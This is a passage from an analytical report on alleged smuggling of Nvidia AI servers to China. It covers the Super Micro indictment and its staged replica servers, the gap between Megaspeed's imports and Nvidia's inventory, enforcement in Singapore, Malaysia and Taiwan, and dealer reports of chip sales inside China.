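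People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OBON was one of Siam AI's suppliers. Some of the $2.5 billion in AI servers may therefore have gone to real Thai users rather than to China. This role also complicates any check on OBON alone, because a supplier may lawfully own far more servers than it can run.

### Comparing the orders with the electricity

In October 2026, after Lui's arrest, American officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have seen the problem in OBON's orders. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, they argued that the servers needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre power, which OBON didn't have. All the AI data centres then running in Thailand used only a few hundred megawatts in total, so a new site of that size would have been national news.

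A rough check suggests that the officials' figure of 100 megawatts is plausible and may be low. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts and a B200 at up to about 1,000. An even mix of 80,000 such chips would draw up to 68 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling.

The power available to a buyer limits how many chips it can run. If 100 megawatts can run 80,000 chips, a buyer with 80,000 chips and ten megawatts can run about 8,000 of them, and the other 72,000 must be in storage, in someone else's data centre or gone. Even at the lower limit of Epoch AI's range, about 40,000 chips would have stayed outside China, and running them would have taken around 50 megawatts. If officials are right about Thailand's small capacity, either many of those chips sat idle or the share that reached China was well above half.

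Nvidia rejected the argument. A spokesperson said that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that a young company can borrow against its servers to obtain data-centre space. By this reasoning, a company could sensibly buy servers before it has anywhere to install them.

That is a reasonable explanation for one order, since a server can arrive long before a building is ready. It is less convincing for purchases that continued over two years, because AI chips lose value as newer models appear and a startup gains little by leaving $2.5 billion of them in boxes. Nvidia also told Bloomberg that Huawei's progress meant Chinese buyers did not need to smuggle its hardware. At a Senate hearing that December, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said he believed computers with its chips were being smuggled by "our customer's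 customer's customer", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

Super Micro's compliance staff apparently asked whether Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. As its purchases grew, the staff held shipments and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang helped produce false lease agreements suggesting that Company-1 had rented enough space. A seller comparing the orders with those leases would have found that they matched. Electricity records would have been harder for the buyer to fake, because a utility or landlord keeps them.

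### Two inspections of the same replicas

Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. Its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China and that the defendants had filled a rented warehouse with "dummy" servers, non-working physical copies. Prosecutors published photographs of some of the dummies.

At eight chips per server, 2,107 servers would hold almost 17,000 chips, or about 30,000 H100e at Epoch AI's mix of chips. That is about a fifth of what $2.5 billion would have bought. It is also almost exactly the number of servers that $510 million would have bought, though that match may be a coincidence. Even if all 2,107 servers had been genuine, most of Company-1's purchases would have been unaccounted for, unless the auditors were checking only part of them.

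The count also depended on an auditor who may not have seen the servers. Prosecutors allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* quotes prosecutors as saying that an auditor who should have been present was instead "offsite, entertaining himself at the front company's expense".

The Commerce Department carried out the second inspection in December 2025. It was a post-shipment verification, an end-use check on goods that have already left the seller. Prosecutors say the defendants reused some of the August replicas. A recording dated December 18, the day before the visit, allegedly captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

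Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection and do not claim in their announcement that it succeeded. Epoch AI notes a long gap between a hold that BIS placed on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 and the indictment, which suggests that BIS already doubted the buyer before anyone visited the warehouse.

Rybicki, an outside commentator, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged "Potemkin warehouse" showed serious compliance failures and that Super Micro's compliance team had apparently not detected the scheme. The indictment suggests a more mixed record, since the team was worried enough to stop shipments, but the audits meant to settle its doubts allegedly gave false reassurance. Super Micro said in August 2026, after an independent review, that its current senior management had not known of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology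 case*.

### Sun's plea and the two remaining defendants

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on October 8, 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, the three conspiracy counts from March and a new count of obstructing justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12, but that can't be when Sun pleaded guilty, because Constantin (2026) reported the plea on October 10 in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

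The agreement requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, EconoTimes reports. He is under home detention in New York, and a judge is due to sentence him on September 8, 2027.

By pleading guilty, Sun admitted taking part in a plan to send controlled servers to China without a licence and in the effort to hide it. The amounts still rest on allegations alone, because press accounts of the plea don't say how many servers he admitted moving. The staging in December is now the best supported part of the case, since there is camera footage and the man whom prosecutors identify in it pleaded guilty to obstruction. The share of the $2.5 billion that reached China is the least supported part, though it matters most for estimating China's compute.

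Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, which gave his trial date as November 2, 2026. Patel (2026) reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the trial had been postponed to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that might help Liaw's defence. EconoTimes reported in December that he is due in court on May 3, 2027. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

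Sun's plea does not bind either man, and a jury could accept that the scheme existed while doubting that Liaw knew of it. A trial would improve the count more than another plea would, because prosecutors would probably have to show the messages and shipping records that support the word "most", and Liaw's lawyers could challenge them.

### What a count of servers can establish

Both inspections relied on boxes, labels and machines that looked right. A serial number sticker identifies a server only while it is attached to that server, and prosecutors allege that Sun and others moved the stickers. Replicas can't run a calculation, so inspectors who switched on a random sample of the machines would have been harder to fool.

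An analyst who accepted the August figure would have counted almost 17,000 chips in Southeast Asia that were allegedly in China. The difference between the two regions' chip totals would then have been wrong by twice that number, because the same chips would have been missing from China's total and included in Southeast Asia's.

The more often cheating buyers pass an inspection, the less a pass should reassure anyone. Suppose that half of 100 suspicious buyers have diverted their servers, and that every honest buyer and 80 percent of the cheating buyers pass. Then 90 buyers pass, 40 of whom cheated, so a pass lowers the chance that a buyer cheated only from 50 percent to 44 percent. If a stricter inspection passed only 10 percent of the cheating buyers, 55 buyers would pass, five of whom cheated, and the chance would fall to about 9 percent. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured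 the real ones.

Company-1 allegedly used some of the same replicas to prepare for the company's auditors and the government's inspectors, so the same deception could have fooled both, and two clean reports would have been little better evidence than one.

The case can't show how often inspections are staged. Investigators found these replicas, but a buyer whose replicas went undetected would still appear in the records as being in good standing. Failed inspections are more informative, since a buyer who can't produce its servers has almost certainly lost control of them. But an empty warehouse in Bangkok would show only that the servers had left. To establish that they went to China, investigators would still need shipping records, messages or someone who saw them arrive.

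## Investigations in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Company-1 allegedly showed inspectors replicas, and the public has no independent count of its chips to compare with its purchases. For Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, customs records of the Nvidia chips it imported can be compared with Nvidia's count of the chips it found at Megaspeed's sites. The two figures differ by about 50,000 chips, and no public source has established where those chips are. Prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan have also brought cases, which involve fewer chips.

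| Case | Quantity in public | Placed in China | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | About 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 catalogued | No established number | US criminal investigation and Entity List entry, no charges |
| Singapore fraud case | About 15,600 H100s, in Epoch AI's estimate | No established number | Fraud charges against three men |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | 74 servers, allegedly | Indictment of nine people |

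### A small company with 136,000 chips

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, which spun it off five months after the US chip controls of October 2022. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, 7Road sold the subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 that company sold it to a Singaporean shell company owned by a local businessman, Tan Yong Pong. Four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

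Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg took the import total from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the data company Big Trade Data, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, an article reposted on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The records covered 136,000 chips, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation.

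The total looks plausible. It works out to about $33,800 per chip, near the top of the range of prices in the American prosecutions.

Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites several times in 2025 and listed the servers and racks they found. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that these were "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs" (GPU is the usual name for this type of chip). The remaining 50,000 chips, 37 percent of the imports, would have cost about $1.7 billion.

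Most of the missing chips are probably Blackwells. Fewer than 68,000 of the imports were older models, so even if Nvidia found every one of those, at least 18,000 of the 86,000 chips on its list were Blackwells. But according to inventory details shared with American officials, Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. Either the 86,000 includes Blackwells that Nvidia counted somewhere else, such as a warehouse, or one of the published numbers is wrong.

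This inconsistency matters because the generation of the missing chips affects the compute total more than any plausible error in their price. If all 50,000 were H100s, they would equal 50,000 H100e. If four fifths were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes, the total would be about 111,000 H100e, or 39 percent of the compute in its list of alleged diversions.

Epoch AI's list includes all 50,000 chips. Without Megaspeed, the list's total would fall from about 282,000 H100e to 171,000. Epoch AI also concluded that Megaspeed is probably not the Company-1 of the Super Micro indictment, because the companies reportedly had different suppliers, so the two entries probably don't count the same chips twice.

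### What could account for the missing 50,000

Diversion to China would explain the gap. Megaspeed's founder had close business ties to China, and Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Blackwell hardware had turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to her. It is unclear how the hardware got there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The hardware shows that somebody got restricted chips into China, but it doesn't establish that they were Megaspeed's missing chips. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg's report on the import records found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

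The chips could also have been in storage. Megaspeed made most of its Nvidia purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule's permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. A legitimate cloud company might well have hurried to buy before then, and might have bought more than it had room to install. At eight chips per server, 50,000 chips would make up 6,250 servers, which would fit in a few large warehouses.

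US officials reportedly found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian site tied to Megaspeed, according to Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), which describes a letter from Senator Tom Cotton asking the Commerce Department to investigate. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the amount in storage matched the number of missing chips.

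Unopened boxes are weak evidence of what is inside them, as the relabelled boxes alleged in the Super Micro case suggest. Jensen Huang later told the Senate that Megaspeed had also blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. A company might legitimately refuse an inspection to protect a customer's confidentiality, but the refusals left Nvidia unable to confirm those shipments. No public account gives the number of chips in them, so how much of the gap they would fill is unknown.

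Storage also becomes a less convincing explanation as time passes. Most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months when Bloomberg reported the gap in December 2025, which is a long time for a cloud company to leave chips idle.

Some chips may have been at data centres that Nvidia never visited. The facilities that Nvidia listed for American officials differed from those that Megaspeed had described in public and in private. A 2024 presentation to investors mentioned a large cluster in an unnamed "specific area". Bloomberg then found a Chinese company with the same branding advertising jobs near Shanghai working on restricted Nvidia chips. An unlisted site could therefore be in Southeast Asia, where it would be lawful, or in China.

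An unlisted site in Malaysia should be fairly easy to find. A cluster of 50,000 Blackwells would draw around 50 megawatts for the chips alone, so the electricity supplier would know about it. Megaspeed or Nvidia could have dispelled most of the suspicion by naming the building, but neither has done so publicly.

Both numbers probably contain counting errors, but the errors would have to be very large to account for the whole gap. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, customs records could list it twice. Converting servers and racks into chip counts could also introduce errors, because a Blackwell system can hold eight chips or 72. Double counting alone would explain the gap only if more than a third of the imported chips in the records were duplicates. Bloomberg's "at least" suggests that the records could also have missed some imports, which would widen the gap.

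Several of these explanations could be partly true. For example, if 20,000 chips were in boxes and 10,000 were duplicates in the records, 20,000 would still be missing, or about 44,000 H100e assuming Epoch AI's mix of chips. This split is hypothetical, but it illustrates how much a single warehouse inventory could reduce the uncertainty.

The inventory would have to be recent, because the servers may have moved. Nvidia saw most of them in autumn 2025 at sites run by Bridge Data Centres (BDC), owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. BDC later cut ties with Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). That raised the question of what would happen to the machines, and Nvidia declined to say whether it had visited since. The 86,000 chips on Nvidia's list were therefore at known addresses in late 2025, but there is no public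 confirmation that they stayed there.

### Two questions for the investigators

American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed moved chips to China without a licence, and whether the company is Chinese in practice despite its registration in Singapore. If it is Chinese, the 2023 rules may have required a US licence for its imports even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. A successful prosecution over billions of dollars' worth of chips would therefore not necessarily show that any of them reached China.

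C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. Nvidia said Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all relevant laws, including US export controls.

In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department took the unusual step of commenting on an open investigation, that of Megaspeed, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate information. According to their timeline, set out in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month BIS agents and Singaporean officers did an end-use check at Megaspeed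 and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges and published no chip count or result of the check.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month as the check, but the customs records show the company importing another batch of Blackwells in late 2025. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a critical article on a conservative opinion site, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that Megaspeed had kept buying chips after the ban and asked whether the ban covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The late batch could also have come from an older order, or through a server maker that already had the chips in stock.

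In mid-November 2025, five months after it stopped selling to Megaspeed, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all the products and would visit again. But Nvidia's list included only 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that customs records indicate Megaspeed imported, or about 63%. Nvidia may have found more chips after compiling the list, or it may have believed that Megaspeed had imported fewer than the records indicate. Either would shrink the gap, but Nvidia hasn't published a figure that would let anyone check.

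The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that an official linked to it. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the department thought the companies could help move advanced chips to buyers the United States had not approved. The entry gives no number of diverted chips.

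Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that Commerce controlled the decision, RedState reports. Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, a Reuters story, Washington had also held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks, to avoid raising tensions with China. Outsiders therefore can't treat the long delay before Megaspeed's listing as evidence that officials had found nothing, or a company's absence from the list as a sign that its chips are accounted for.

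McGuire also doubted that the entry would cut off Megaspeed's supply, because the entry lacks a designation that extends US control to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate rule already covers advanced Nvidia chips wherever they are made, and that BIS will by default deny licences for a listed company. Megaspeed would also have needed a licence for new chips under the country rule that took effect four days earlier.

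### Contracts worth $13.3 billion

Soon after the listing, Reuters reported on internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, in which Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, almost three times the value of its known imports. But the records do not show any hardware reaching China, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, a repost of the Reuters story.

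The $13.3 billion total covers approvals for equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans, so Megaspeed did not necessarily buy that much in chips. The same server could be counted more than once, in an order to a supplier, a customer's deposit and the loan that financed it. Some of the orders may also have been cancelled or never delivered, especially after Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

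Two entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and one of the seven companies on the new list. One is a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 computing systems, and the other is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system, roughly twelve times what Lui allegedly paid for an eight-chip server. Each system was therefore probably a rack of 72 chips, in which case the deposit would cover about 44,000 chips and the order about 32,000.

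Apex appears to have wanted between 32,000 and 76,000 Blackwells' worth of compute from Megaspeed. The upper figure is the sum of the two entries, and is more than half of all the chips Megaspeed is known to have imported. But both entries amended an existing agreement to supply computing power, and the price per system is almost the same, so one may be a revised version of the other.

The Apex contracts also help explain how Megaspeed, with $5.7 million in cash, could order billions of dollars of hardware. Reuters had earlier reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. In *MegaSpeed*, a short review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel name Alibaba as Megaspeed's primary customer. They could not get access to any of Megaspeed's cloud services for testing, as one would expect if a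 single customer had reserved the capacity.

If Alibaba was paying to use chips in Malaysia, Megaspeed had a commercial reason to keep them there, and the compute should be counted as remote access. The contracts are therefore some evidence against large-scale diversion, but not strong evidence, because a contract for computing power would also be a good cover for delivering the machines themselves, and the records don't show who ultimately used the compute. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

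### Jensen Huang's testimony

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang on December 3, 2026, after reports of his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, raised the diversion of chips to Chinese-owned companies and Chinese developers' use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

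Huang conceded that smuggling was happening but said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips and was still investigating the company and its affiliates, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the no-sale list after the blocked inspections. Teter had testified separately the day before, and The Korea Times describes the two men's accounts as contradictory.

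Senators compared this testimony with Huang's assurances in 2025. Boudreaux reports in *Lawmakers Accuse Nvidia CEO Of Dodging Questions About AI Chip Smuggling* that Elizabeth Warren asked why he had repeatedly said in public that there was "no evidence of any chip diversion" when newspapers were already describing it. Huang replied that his statements had been truthful. According to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, he told another senator that he first suspected diversion "around 2025" and had learned of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024.

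Even if Huang is right, his account reveals little about the missing chips, because Nvidia's visits could not show where they had gone. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in finding nothing, since proof of diversion would have embarrassed it and encouraged tighter controls. The evidence behind the investigators' suspicions is also inconclusive. They had the sales records from 2025 and had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, yet by December 2026 they had charged nobody at the company. Until one side publishes an inventory, an estimate for Megaspeed has to run from zero to about 50,000 chips, as Epoch AI's does.

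### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed under its own laws. Police detained Alice Huang for questioning and restricted her travel. By December 2025 they had released her, and she was assisting the investigation. RedState reports that the authorities held her passport for eight months while asking the United States for help tracing server shipments, and that two people familiar with the case described limited cooperation from Washington.

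Singapore's only public prosecution over AI servers began in February 2025, when it charged three men with fraud. Prosecutors accuse them of lying to server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so a company doesn't break Singaporean law merely by sending an Nvidia chip somewhere in violation of US rules, but lying to a supplier to get the chip is a crime.

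Prosecutors have to prove that the buyers knowingly made false statements, but not that a server reached China, so a conviction might not show where the servers ended up. K. Shanmugam, then the law minister, said in March 2025 that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that officials did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

Epoch AI nevertheless includes the case in its list of diversions to China, in two rows. The row named after Li Ming, one of the accused, lists about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million. The row for Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company, lists about 10,000 worth $250 million. Both work out to exactly $25,000 per chip, so Epoch AI evidently estimated the total of 15,600 chips by dividing the dollar amounts by a flat price.

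The suppliers were selling complete servers, so the $35,300 per chip in Lui's January 2024 purchase may be a better guide. At that price, $390 million would buy about 11,000 chips, or 30 percent fewer than Epoch AI's figure. The number that reached China would be lower still if some of the servers stayed in Malaysia.

A source has since told Bloomberg that some of the Blackwell servers in Shanghai had first been sold to Aperia Cloud Services, according to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo (*У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США*). If the source is right, these servers would be in addition to the older H100s in Epoch AI's row. The claim comes from one anonymous person, and the published account gives no quantity.

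### Malaysia's permits

Megaspeed's main sites are in Malaysia, and servers in several of the American cases allegedly passed through the country. In July 2025 the Malaysian government announced that it would require permits for all exports and transfers of Nvidia chips, according to MEXC. It also relied on a catch-all clause in its Strategic Trade Act, which requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving an unlisted item if they know or suspect that someone will misuse it.

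Since July 2025, Malaysia's permit rule has made it an offence there to ship diverted chips onward without a permit. Before then, a trader who sent Nvidia servers from Malaysia to China could be breaking American law, but Malaysian customs had no chip-specific permit to ask for. Officers can now stop a shipment because it lacks the permit, without having to prove that it breaks US rules.

Megaspeed bought most of its chips before May 15, 2025, and any that left Malaysia before the rule began would not have needed the new permit. Malaysia's trade ministry could therefore have been correct when it said in late 2025 that there was no clear evidence of violations, even if chips had gone to China that spring.

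The permits will probably be of limited use for counting smuggled chips, because a smuggler who is already lying to the supplier can ship the servers as something else, and the 30-day notice depends on companies reporting their own suspicions. The records are more useful for checking innocent explanations. If a company says its missing servers went to Indonesia or Thailand after July 2025, there should be a permit for the transfer, and investigators can ask to see it.

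Malaysia responded quickly to the American listing in November 2026. The trade ministry said only two of the seven companies, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, were Malaysian, and that the country would not let anyone use it to get around export controls. NextShark, citing the Malaysian newspaper The Star, reports that the government will tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven. Any of their servers still in those data centres would have to change owners, move or shut down. An official inventory then could settle much of the Megaspeed question, but the government has not publicly promised one.

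### Taiwan's indictment

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, have indicted nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of them entered China. With eight chips in each, the 130 servers would hold 1,040 chips and the 74 would hold 592. If a B300 counts for about as much as a B200, the alleged shipments amount to roughly 1,500 H100e, less than Hsu admitted delivering.

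The Keelung figures are small but unusually useful because they separate the servers in the scheme from the servers that arrived. Of the 130 servers, 57 percent allegedly arrived, so a headline based on all 130 would overstate deliveries by about three quarters. The headline values in the Hsu and Super Micro cases are not broken down this way. One case can't establish a general rate, but it is a reason not to assume that every server in an indictment crossed the border.

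The allegation has not been proven, and it is unclear what happened to the other 56 servers. They may have been intercepted, sold elsewhere or still waiting for shipment when the investigation began. If the defendants had already sent some of them by a route that prosecutors could not document, the figure of 74 would be too low.

Taiwan is in a good position to produce this kind of count because many servers are assembled there. Its authorities can compare a manufacturer's sales with the goods declared at the port, and Taiwan has its own permit system for exports of strategic high-tech goods. Singapore's fraud charges focus on what a buyer told the seller, so the evidence is likely to be strongest about the order and the false customer. American conspiracy charges can cover messages and bank transfers in several countries, but they don't require a delivery, as in the Zheng case.

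To trace a single server from sale to final destination, an investigator might need the sales record from Taiwan or the United States, the company files from Singapore and the customs record from Malaysia. Singapore's reported difficulty in getting American help with Megaspeed therefore makes it harder to count any chips that reached China, as well as to prosecute the case. The police could question the company's founder and hold her passport, but they were asking another government where the servers had gone.

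## Reports from resellers and data centres inside China

Police and prosecutors in other countries have mostly tracked servers on their way to China, while reporters have looked for them inside China, where the trade is legal. Since 2024, reporters have interviewed dealers, read sales contracts and searched the loan documents of data-centre companies. The largest numbers come from dealers' accounts and construction plans. The reports that identify particular machines cover fewer than a thousand chips.

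### What dealers told reporters in 2024

The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (2024) found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they claimed were restricted Nvidia chips. Its reporters contacted 25 of them. Many of the sellers they verified claimed to get dozens of high-end chips a month, and most took orders in advance for delivery within weeks. The reporters also confirmed purchases with Chinese buyers and examined transaction records, customs filings and photographs of chips for sale.

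In March 2024 a Shenzhen merchant received 20 Nvidia processors from Singapore and 40 from an exporter in Taiwan, according to customs filings that didn't name the model. The merchant told the reporters that they were A100s. If so, the 60 chips amount to about 19 H100 equivalents, rather than the 60 they would amount to if they were H100s.

A month later the New York Times published an investigation by Swanson and Fu, *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*. According to Epoch AI, the Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor in Shenzhen's electronics market said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. The article also drew on more than 85 interviews with American officials, executives and industry analysts rather than sellers.

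Another business owner told Swanson and Fu that he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed them photographs and a message arranging an April delivery for $103 million. These are better evidence than a price list, though the message doesn't prove that the delivery took place.

The price also leaves the number of chips uncertain. For 2,000 chips, $103 million works out to about $51,500 each, while the dealers in the Journal's report were asking $32,400 for an H100. The Journal put a complete eight-chip server at $300,000 or more, and at $300,000 the same money would buy about 2,700 chips.

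Big orders like this one make up most of the count. Epoch AI's list of smuggling reports includes the $103 million sale and deals by two brokers, known as William and Mike, for 2,400 and 4,800 chips. These three deals total about 9,200 chips. The Shenzhen merchant's 60 chips and the six that a student carried from Singapore in his luggage add little, so an error about one broker's deal would change the total more than errors about dozens of small shops.

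Dealers have reasons to exaggerate their stock, because a shop that seems well supplied attracts customers and can take orders before it has found the chips. The Wall Street Journal warned that sellers might be advertising chips they did not have or offering refurbished older ones, though it thought counterfeits of Nvidia's best chips would be nearly impossible to make.

Adding up dealers' sales can also overstate the number of chips even when every dealer is honest, because the same chips are often sold more than once. If an importer sells 50 chips to a wholesaler, who sells them to a shop, which sells them to a university, all three sellers can truthfully report selling 50, and a reporter who adds up their answers gets 150. Such resale does happen: the Journal interviewed a Singapore broker known as "Brother Jiang" whose customers included both AI companies and chip resellers.

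Adding the Journal's 70 distributors to the Times' 100 stores would probably count many businesses twice, because the two newspapers published a month apart. Epoch AI uses such counts in its estimate of the whole market, multiplying the number of vendors by an assumed volume for each.

### A billion dollars of sales in three months

By March 2025, traders in China were offering servers with Blackwell chips, some promising delivery within six weeks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by WorldECR (2025). In April the United States restricted sales of the H20 to China. Wu and Olcott (2025) estimated in the Financial Times that Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips over the next three months.

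The figure comes from dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. A contract is stronger evidence than an advertisement because it commits a buyer to a price and a quantity, but it doesn't show that the seller delivered. Most of the trade was in B200s, sold in eight-chip servers that each weighed almost 150 kg with packaging. By July a server cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan, or up to $489,000.

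At $489,000 per server, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 servers containing 16,400 B200s, or about 41,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that some of the money was spent on older, cheaper chips and estimates about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. The two estimates differ much more in chip count than in compute. Using American prices would overstate the number of chips, because Chinese buyers were paying about 50 percent more for similar products.

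One seller, a company in Anhui province whose name translates as "Gate of the Era", accounted for close to $400 million of the total. It was founded only in February 2025. People with knowledge of the deals said it had obtained at least two shipments of a few hundred servers each since mid-May. At the July price, $400 million would buy about 800 servers, which is consistent with those shipments. The reporters visited the company's registered office and found that the company had not moved in.

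Gate of the Era sold some of its servers through secondary distributors. If the contracts Wu and Olcott used included both its sales to distributors and the distributors' sales to data centres, the $1 billion total includes some servers twice. They don't say whether they removed such repeat sales.

The Financial Times total also overlaps with the Super Micro indictment. Many of the B200 servers came from Super Micro, according to industry insiders, product specifications and photographs of packaging that the reporters saw. Prosecutors allege $510 million worth of server deliveries between late April and mid-May 2025, and the newspaper found that B200s became widely available in China in mid-May. With a 50 percent markup, those servers would have sold for about $765 million, three quarters of the newspaper's total.

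Nobody has matched the two sets of servers. Epoch AI calls the overlap unclear because the market also had servers from Dell and Asus, and smaller smugglers may have brought in their own Super Micro machines. Still, adding the newspaper's billion to the prosecutors' total would probably count many machines twice.

Multiplying the three months by four to get an annual rate would also be wrong. Several distributors said that sales fell noticeably after the US government announced in July that it would allow the H20 again. Epoch AI could not tell whether sales recovered once China restricted H20 imports.

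The same article contains much weaker claims. A distributor said he had sold ten GB200 racks, Nvidia's largest system at the time, for nearly 40 million yuan each. The Financial Times could not verify this. Ten racks would hold 720 chips, or about 1,800 H100e, more than Hsu is believed to have delivered in the Texas case.

### Plans for 115,000 chips in the western deserts

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported in *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* that Chinese firms aimed to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres. Its reporters drew this from investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. They found no explanation in the documents of how the companies would get the chips, and no evidence that China had amassed, or could amass, so many.

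Local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 AI data centre projects in the last quarter of 2024. By June 2025 at least seven were under construction or had won contracts to supply AI computing, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). The plans placed about 70 percent of the 115,000 Nvidia chips, or 80,500, at one site in Yiwu county, Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. A cluster of that size could train a leading AI model.

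A planning document shows what a developer wanted or thought officials would like to hear. Xinjiang offered data-centre investors a 20 percent discount on electricity and other incentives, so applicants had reason to list the best chips in large numbers. The energy company Nyocor planned to install about 5,000 H100s, but only 2,000 in its first phase. Construction continued in Yiwu, but a finished building could hold Huawei chips or be half empty.

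American officials were sceptical at first. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that China had about 25,000 restricted chips. People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg they knew of no smuggling network able to obtain more than 100,000 such chips and send them to one place. But none of them had known about the Xinjiang projects before Bloomberg asked, so they may have missed shipments too.

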